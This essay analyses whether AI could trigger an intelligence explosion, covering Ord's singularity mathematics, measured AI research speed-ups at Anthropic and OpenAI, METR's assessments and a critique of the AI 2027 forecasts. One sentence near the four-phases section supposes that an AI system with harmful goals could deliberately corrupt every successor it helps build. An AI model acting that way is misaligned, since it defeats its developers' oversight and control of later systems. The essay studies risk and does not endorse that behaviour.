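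This objection is probably the best reason to doubt a sudden explosion from software alone. It is a weaker reason to expect AI progress to stop, because companies are still buying more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise says that limits on computing power and data may slow software progress.

### Superexponential growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every case of superexponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A. He replaces it with a general function, dA/dt = f(A). A small rise of dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

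t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular only if this total is finite. It is finite for A^1.2 but not for A log A, although A log A also grows faster than A. With A log A, the level follows a double exponential, such as 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, in which the number of zeros doubles at each step. Doubling times shrink towards zero, but the level is finite on every date.

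Growth proportional to A log A could arise in practice if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from each other. If that benefit rises with the logarithm of the population, their total output is proportional to A log A. Ord admits that a little duplicated effort could easily spoil this, so he would consider the result an interesting footnote if it stood alone.

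The case for growth without a singularity becomes much stronger when rounds of improvement take time. Feedback in a smooth equation acts instantly, whereas a new AI system has to exist before it can help design the next one. Take the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. The smooth version reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, the levels are

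1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

This growth is extremely fast but never becomes infinite. After one year, when the smooth equation reaches infinity, the level is only 2.

### Generation time

Ord's singularity theorem is about generation time, the length of one full round. When improvement comes in rounds, growth is singular exactly when two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds can happen before some date.
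2. The level grows without bound over those rounds.

If only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, the level is finite at every date. If infinitely many rounds fit before some date but their gains have a finite total, the level stays below some limit up to that date. If infinitely many rounds fit and their gains add up to more than any finite amount, the level passes every finite value before that date.

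| Generation times, in years | Change in each round | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Multiplies A by 2^A | No |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … | Multiplies A by 2^A | No |
| 2, 1, ½, ¼, … | Adds 1 | Yes, after 4 years |
| 2, 1, ½, ¼, … | Adds 1, ½, ¼, … | No |

The generation times in the second row shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit (a million rounds take about 14 years). Even enormous gains in each round can't make up for this, whereas tiny gains are enough in the third row.

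The generation times of 2, 1 and ½ come from Solomonoff's model, in which AI researchers double the speed of their own chips in each generation. To keep to that schedule in practice, AI would eventually have to design and manufacture new chips in weeks, then hours, then seconds.

Suppose instead that no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. This minimum prevents a singularity, but chip speed still ends up doubling every month, increasing about 4,000-fold a year.

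Training is often the slowest part of a round for AI software. It can take months for a leading model, and Eth and Davidson accept that this could hold back an explosion. But they reply that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model with 10 times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Progress can keep accelerating as long as each training run is somewhat shorter than the last. Developers could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

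Ord still expects training times to reach a minimum. Some loops are already very fast, since an AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. But these loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit.

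Doubling times can shrink while the generation time stays the same. Suppose each round takes a year, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time in those years is 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Shortening doubling times, like those in METR's data since 2019, are therefore evidence of superexponential growth but not of an approaching singularity.

Ord's argument makes a literal singularity look very unlikely, though few researchers expected one. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. He notes that AI could be dangerous even if it left the shape of the curve unchanged and only made research ten times faster, so that each year brought a decade of progress.

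### What returns over a finite period can show

Ord argues that researchers can't determine whether an explosion is coming by measuring p during the next few years, because whether growth is singular depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Measurements cover only the levels that AI has already passed through.

Suppose p is 1.2 while software improves a thousandfold, then drops to 0.8 because the easy ideas have run out. Early measurements would correctly show superexponential growth, but extrapolating them would predict a singularity that never happens. Conversely, if p is 0.8 until AI learns to do an essential research task that previously only people could do, and 1.2 afterwards, extrapolating the early data would wrongly predict a fizzle. A measured p above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is proof.

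The measurements would also have to be very precise. If p is 1.05, the fifth doubling takes 13% less time than the first, and the model reaches infinity in a finite time. If p is 0.95, the fifth doubling takes 15% more time, and each later one takes longer still. With error bars as wide as METR's, nobody could reliably tell these cases apart over five doublings.

Another problem with historical values of r is that they come from periods when research effort grew fairly steadily, whereas automation could multiply it a thousandfold in a short time. A sudden increase might cause far more duplicated effort than gradual hiring did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring the returns to research when growth is not steady as an open problem.

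Better evidence would show how p changes as AI improves, how quickly generation times are falling, and how much further they could fall. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

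## Looking for the feedback in the data

If AI were speeding up its own development, it would first do a growing share of the research. The same researchers with the same computing power would then produce more research, and AI capability would rise faster as a result.

The first can easily happen without the other two. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a researcher's week, and AI now writes nearly all of it, making that part ten times faster. The week's work still takes 73% as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. If the researcher also has to check the code, the gain is smaller. Even a rise in research output may not speed up capability gains, because it could just offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

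### AI's share of the work

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, regardless of their importance, so a thousand lines of routine tests count for far more than a one-line fix to a training algorithm.

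Anthropic published a measure closer to research in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none autonomously.

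OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim is about which tasks AI can do, so it could be true even if OpenAI's research has not become much faster.

Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they benefit when their models look useful to researchers. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

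### More research from the same people and chips

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note, METR suggests several reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. People may also use it to write low-stakes code they would never have written by hand and that is only 5–20% as valuable as their normal code. Some may also be producing code because they enjoy it, even though it adds nothing to their research.

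For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they didn't save anyone four years.

The same gap appears outside AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

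Staff surveys give lower figures than counts of code. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In METR's wider survey of technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Even these estimates may be too high. The same respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but in METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies covered different people and measured different things.

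A follow-up trial suggests that newer tools do save time, though not conclusively. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. The real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR now considers this trial design unreliable.

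A company's research also speeds up less than its researchers do, because research needs computing power as well as labour. METR guessed in a July note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. That fits a formula in which research output rises with researcher productivity to the power of 0.55. On that formula, the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported would make research 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic put the overall gain "well short of" double when it released the model, so its staff were probably too optimistic.

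#### What AI does well in research

AI is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

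A METR experiment shows why such gains may not last. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that outside programmers have spent a lot of time optimising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to have run out of easy improvements. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer.

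Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what to do next. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a better step than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged all the answers. On these results, Claude may be quite useful for catching a researcher's mistakes but still a poor replacement for a good researcher.

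### Has progress doubled?

A doubling in the pace of progress is a natural test of whether the feedback has become important. In a September 2026 system card (the safety document released with a new model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out that month, was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

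METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the source of the estimate that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

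These numbers conflict less with Anthropic's finding than they seem to. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But METR's 80% applies to the acceleration in October 2026, while 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. If the pace rose during that year, AI's current effect could be larger.

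The 1.9 is also uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved in the jump at Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but didn't publish the details.

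METR and Anthropic disagree about how close Anthropic is to its own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further and thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

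Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even though it had access to that evidence.

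METR also collected informal polls. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Raised to the same power of 0.55, a 12-fold productivity gain would make research nearly four times as fast, about twice the speed-up METR found in capability. The polls could be badly inflated, or the newest tools may have arrived too recently to affect the scores.

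### How strong the loop would have to be

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists try to calculate whether the feedback can sustain itself, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (the latest version is from September 2026). They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. It happens when

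r × g × s > 1

The three quantities trace one trip around the loop:

- **r** is the return to research, as in Eth and Davidson's model. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1.
- **g** is how much research effort rises, proportionally, when AI improves by one ECI point.
- **s** is how many ECI points better AI gets when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They estimate 6.5 points from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. This equals 15 points for each tenfold increase.

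With r at 1 and s at 6.5, g has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, the economists took Opus 4.8's 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. They assumed that productivity had risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff reported. This gives a gain of (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, per point. The loop would then have a bit more than half the required strength, even with a productivity figure that the economists consider very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

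The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the assumptions | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, not 3 | 7% |
| Research effort grows 5-fold each year, not 3-fold | 23% |

The tenfold rate in the second row is one of the published estimates the economists list, and it would put the 9% gain above the threshold. The third row is also plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may recently have grown much faster than before.

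An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Suppose Anthropic's staff are right that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newer internal model, and that this productivity counts fully as research effort. Then the gain per point exceeds 15% if the newer model is less than about 4.5 ECI points better. Outsiders don't know the actual difference, and an informal poll is poor evidence for a doubling, but the calculation shows that it would take little to reverse the result. In a separate note, two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, July 2026).

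Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage 10 times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient only raises this to 1.98. The economists call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at the broader skills that matter to the economy.

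### Naam's argument from OpenAI's tasks

Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker, and would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Much of the difference could come from different estimates of how much AI has sped up research. If the speedup over those 16 ECI points were 1.5-fold instead of fourfold, it would be only 2.5% per point, and the loop would need to be six times as strong.

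Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the period as a whole. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours. Naam calculates from ECI scores that GPT-5.6 Sol's should have been about four hours, 16 times what OpenAI observed. He accepts that METR's and OpenAI's tasks aren't directly comparable.

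This is good evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over to research, but weaker evidence that AI isn't improving at research. OpenAI's later figures show that success rates on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. An 80% horizon of 15 minutes depends mostly on how often models fail at short tasks, so it could stay flat while models improved a lot on long ones. Staff may also give the models harder work as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate.

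AI doesn't need to be reliable to be useful, either. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its three-hour tasks, and a researcher spends ten minutes checking each result and does the failed tasks by hand. The average task then takes the researcher 100 minutes instead of 180, a 1.8-fold speed-up, even though the agent's 80% horizon could be very short. But Naam is right that a loop without people would require far more reliability, since small failures add up over weeks of work.

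Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes two other positions. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went very quickly from failing at simple arithmetic to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. He thinks AI research is similar work, where persistence yields many easy gains. The NanoGPT experiment counts against his view, because its agents quickly ran out of easy gains.

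Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts something in between, with progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. It argues that AI becomes essential to AI development, but that adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and waste. This prediction would fit Anthropic's figures for code and the steady rise in the best ECI score, but it fits METR's estimate for Anthropic less well.

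### Separating the feedback from other causes

AI companies have also been hiring people, buying chips and inventing new training methods. Steady growth in staff and chips can explain steady progress, but that growth would have to speed up to explain an acceleration. Cunningham and his co-authors measure the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. If a third of spending goes on staff, whose numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on computing power, which grows 3.3-fold, research effort grows about 3-fold a year. If computing power started growing 6-fold a year, research effort would grow 4.5-fold, and algorithmic progress would eventually become about 36% faster with no help from AI.

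METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. This rules out one important rival explanation, but most research computing power may go to uses other than training. The economists cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. An outsider would need to check the growth in computing power for experiments separately.

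New training methods are harder to rule out. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so the causes of the 2024 speed-up are hard to separate. The effect of one new method should fade once companies have fully adopted it, whereas the effect of feedback should grow as the tools improve.

#### Holding compute fixed

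The most direct check is to train models with old and new methods on the same amount of computing power, and see how quickly the results improve. If improvement speeds up after researchers get better AI tools, but growth in staff and in computing power for experiments doesn't, AI is the likely cause. The test has to use large models, because a test on small ones could miss much of the progress. One estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is that algorithms for initial training improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones.

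Companies could make the feedback much easier to detect by publishing a few aggregate figures. The economists ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

#### Tracking generation times

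Companies could also report their generation times, as Ord suggests. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also suggests measuring how much of each improvement reaches the next system. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The gaps between these models are short, but they aren't necessarily generation times. A company can train several models side by side, and a new model counts as a new generation only if the previous one did much of the work on it.

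#### Running trials

The ideal experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but it would be very expensive. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

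They also call for a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. The trial could give some researchers the newest model and others an older one, instead of taking AI away completely as METR's trials did. Researchers might be more willing to accept this, and it would measure something close to g, the least certain number in the calculation. With a threshold of 15% per point, a model that scores five ECI points more would have to roughly double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. A trial that followed teams for several months should be able to detect an effect that large.

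## Combining slope, curvature and ceiling

Even if AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough to accelerate, the effect depends on how much room is left below the ceiling. The returns exponent p makes this easy to calculate. Each doubling of capability takes q = 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so if the first doubling takes one unit of time, n doublings take

T = (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If p is 1, every doubling takes one unit and T is simply n.

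| Room below the ceiling | p = 1.2 | p = 1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings (8-fold) | 2.6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |

Whether p is 0.8 or 1.2 matters a lot only if the ceiling is far away. Accelerating progress takes only about 25% less time than slowing progress to reach a ceiling three doublings away, but a fourteenth of the time to reach one 20 doublings away.

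The table assumes that growth doesn't weaken until capability reaches the ceiling. If growth instead weakens gradually, by the logistic factor 1 − A/K, the growth rate peaks when capability reaches (p − 1)/p of the ceiling, which is one-sixth if p is 1.2. If capability can rise eightfold, the growth rate increases by only about 1% before it starts to fall. That increase would be undetectable in noisy data, and the whole curve would look like an ordinary S-curve. If capability can rise a thousandfold, the growth rate more than doubles, and if it can rise a millionfold, the growth rate increases about ninefold.

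The current slope sets the time scale. If the first doubling takes four months, a thousandfold rise takes about two years with p at 1.2 and almost seven years with p at 0.8. But if automation speeds up research so that the first doubling takes one month, the same rise takes only 20 months even with p at 0.8. A steep start can therefore make up for falling growth rates, provided the ceiling is high enough.

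### What each combination implies

| Growth rate | Ceiling | Intelligence explosion? | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Distant | Yes, if the rise lasts | Highest, because capability can rise a long way before anyone has time to react |
| Rising | Near | A short burst at most | Depends on whether AI can do serious harm below the ceiling |
| Falling | Distant | Not a self-sustaining one, though a steep start can still produce a large, fast rise | Can eventually be as high as in the first row, usually with more time to prepare |
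| Falling | Near | No | Comes mostly from systems only somewhat better than today's |

Whether the case in the third row could count as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon require only that AI far surpass humanity fairly rapidly, which could happen even as the growth rate fell, if growth started fast enough. It would not count under a definition that requires each improvement to speed up the next.

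A nearby ceiling wouldn't necessarily make AI safe either. A ceiling eight times above a 16-hour time horizon would still allow AI to do software tasks that take a person about three working weeks.

Progress can also be dangerous without continuing to accelerate. With the constant tenfold speed-up that Ord imagines, a measure that had doubled every four months would double every 12 days. After the initial jump in speed, the measure would follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a test for curvature would show none.

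Such a speed-up would greatly widen the gap between competitors. At one doubling every four months, a company three months behind the leader is behind by a factor of 1.7. If both companies progressed ten times faster, a three-month lag would mean being behind by a factor of about 180. Ord thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Each new model would also be a bigger jump, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Safety research and public understanding might not speed up as much as AI capabilities.

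Ord mentions another danger that comes from automation itself and doesn't depend on speed. If AI systems build their successors, a single system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it.

### Ord's four phases

The growth rate doesn't have to keep rising or keep falling. Ord sketches a long S-curve for an intelligence explosion, with four phases numbered 0 to 3. As an example, suppose each round of improvement doubles capability. The first automated round takes 12 months and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, but no round can take less than a month. Capability has a ceiling of about a million times its level when automation begins.

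| Phase | What sets the pace | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Human-speed exponential | Research by people | Capability doubles every 12 months |
| 1. Acceleration | AI takes over research and shortens each round | 12 doublings in 4.7 years |
| 2. Machine-speed exponential | Rounds can't get any shorter | Capability doubles every month |
| 3. Plateau | The ceiling | Capability reaches half the ceiling about 8 months after phase 1 ends, then levels off |

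Someone who extrapolated phase 1 would predict a singularity after exactly five years. By then, capability in this example is about 65,000 times its starting level and doubling every month, so they would be right to forecast an explosion, even though capability does not become infinite.

The order of the phases depends on two limits, the capability ceiling and the minimum length of a round. If the ceiling were only 1,000 times the starting level, capability would reach it while rounds were still getting shorter, and there would be no machine-speed exponential. If no round could take less than ten months, phase 1 would end almost immediately and the rest of the rise would be a slightly faster exponential.

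Ord adds that the growth rate would rise more slowly towards the end of phase 1, so no simple superexponential formula would fit the whole phase. This makes his sketch hard to test in advance, because early data contain little information about when the acceleration will end. He offers it as a plausible path, and it assumes that each round improves capability by about the same factor until the ceiling is close.

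### How quick and how big

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, combines slope, curvature and ceiling in a simulation. The simulation starts when AI has fully automated AI research and estimates how much progress would then come from software alone. Each run draws three inputs at random.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times |
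| Returns to research (Eth and Davidson's r) | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into that time. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including progress from more and better hardware.

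The first result could come mostly from the slope. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 3. On these figures, software accounts for a bit less than half of recent progress. If software progress became 8 times as fast and accelerated no further, it would deliver about 3.7 years of overall progress in one year.

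Ten years of progress in one year is much harder to achieve. Without acceleration, it would take an initial speed-up of about 22 times. It also needs a ceiling at least ten orders of magnitude away, because a year of recent progress is about one order of magnitude. If the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about half of them put the ceiling closer than that, which rules out ten years of progress in those runs however strong the feedback is.

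The result therefore depends heavily on the distance to the limits, which is also the least certain input. One author says he included improvements beyond the efficiency of the human brain after a reviewer suggested them, because leaving them out would have biased the estimate downward. He accepts that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

A wider range would also put more probability on small values. With a range of 3 to 32 orders of magnitude, about 20% of draws would be above 20 and about 29% would be below 6. The original range excludes both. The 60% and 20% figures are useful for seeing how the inputs combine, but they are not measured probabilities.

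### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Its supporting document, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the forecast's two methods extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to the length needed for a superhuman coder. One forecaster thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, while another, Eli Lifland, thought a 10-year horizon would be needed. In the model, 45% of the weight was on a superexponential curve, on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Most of the rest was on an exponential.

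This is the formula from the start of this section, with a growth factor d in place of q. The table shows how much the results depend on d.

| Growth factor d | Time to a horizon of 1.5 months | Time to a horizon of 10 years | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 months | 37 months | After 45 months |
| 0.92 | 32 months | 42 months | After 56 months |
| 0.95 | 36 months | 51 months | After 90 months |
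| 1 (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 1.05 | 57 months | 109 months | Never |

Choosing 0.9 instead of 1 halves the wait for the 10-year threshold. It also makes the choice of threshold matter much less, since raising it from 1.5 months to 10 years adds 8 months on the superexponential curve, compared with 28 months on the exponential.

These figures leave out the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap, and the speed-up from AI helping with research. The model added that speed-up to every curve, so even its "exponential" version accelerated over time. Separately, a d below 1 means that each doubling of the horizon needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the last.

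#### The critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. One objection was that the time until the horizon becomes infinite equals the first doubling time divided by 1 − d, so the starting horizon has no effect on it. When a reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median forecast for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035.

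The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. With d at 0.9, a doubling from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years.

That answers the objection well, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the first doubling time. If the doubling time at a 15-minute horizon were 6 months, the horizon would become infinite after 60 months instead of 45. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had raised its median estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6.

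titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the data. It says that its case for superexponential growth rests mainly on the conceptual arguments about infinite horizons and transferable planning skills. It now thinks it should have given the superexponential curve more than 45% of the weight.

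Those arguments support some kind of acceleration much better than they support any particular value of d. Lifland tried to estimate d by judging how hard different doublings would be before looking at what his answers implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. On these estimates, the horizon would accelerate gently at first and sharply later, which no constant d can reproduce. He settled on 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fits past data badly. He acknowledges that these are rough intuitions.

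#### The correction

titotal found a more straightforward mistake by running the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 research was slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug in the way the code filled in research speed-ups between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder.

The speed-up was 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end. Lifland had meant to calculate the halfway speed-up from the geometric mean of the gains above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or about 1.9 times. The code instead used the geometric mean of the full speed-ups, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1 times. Fixing this alone made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

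Corrections prompted by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, together with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median on this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500 but still rejects most of titotal's criticisms. The group is right that 30% is far from negligible, but a forecast that moved by more than two years after corrections to its code and assumptions was too imprecise to single out a year.

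The best-known graph, the superexponential curve on the AI 2027 website, didn't come from the timelines model. The group had drawn it separately to illustrate the scenario, and a coding error gave it the wrong shape. Members of the group then cited new METR results that landed near this curve as weak support for AI 2027. In its reply, the group apologises for the error but points out that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so the new results would have looked more favourable against the real path. It also accepts that the results were mostly evidence about the speed of progress, not about superexponential growth.

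The 80% horizon rose from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Starting from the same 15 minutes, the curve with d at 0.9 gives 2.6 hours for April 2026, the exponential with 4.5-month doublings gives 2 hours, and METR's original seven-month doubling gives just under one hour. The forecasters were right to expect faster growth than the long-run trend, but METR's error bars are much too wide to choose between the first two curves, and its tasks changed in the meantime. The difference between those two curves still matters because by February 2028 the first gives about five years and the second 64 hours.

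#### A ceiling set by judgement

The second method began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks for AI. The forecasters fitted an S-curve to estimate when AI would score 1.5, which they took to be the level of the best human experts. They set the curve's ceiling at 2.0 by judgement. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it was close to the score AI had already reached.

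The forecasters reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25, all of which are above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the target.

The AI Futures Project defends setting the ceiling by judgement, and says it drew on METR's estimates of the highest possible score. This is reasonable, since early data can't determine a ceiling. A fair test of sensitivity would still have included a ceiling below 1.5, or explained why one was impossible. But the fitted curve only informed the forecast, and the forecasters themselves chose the dates that went into the simulation.

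#### The later model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did. A significant reason is that it assumes smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated. It keeps the same type of superexponential curve, with a median d of 0.92.

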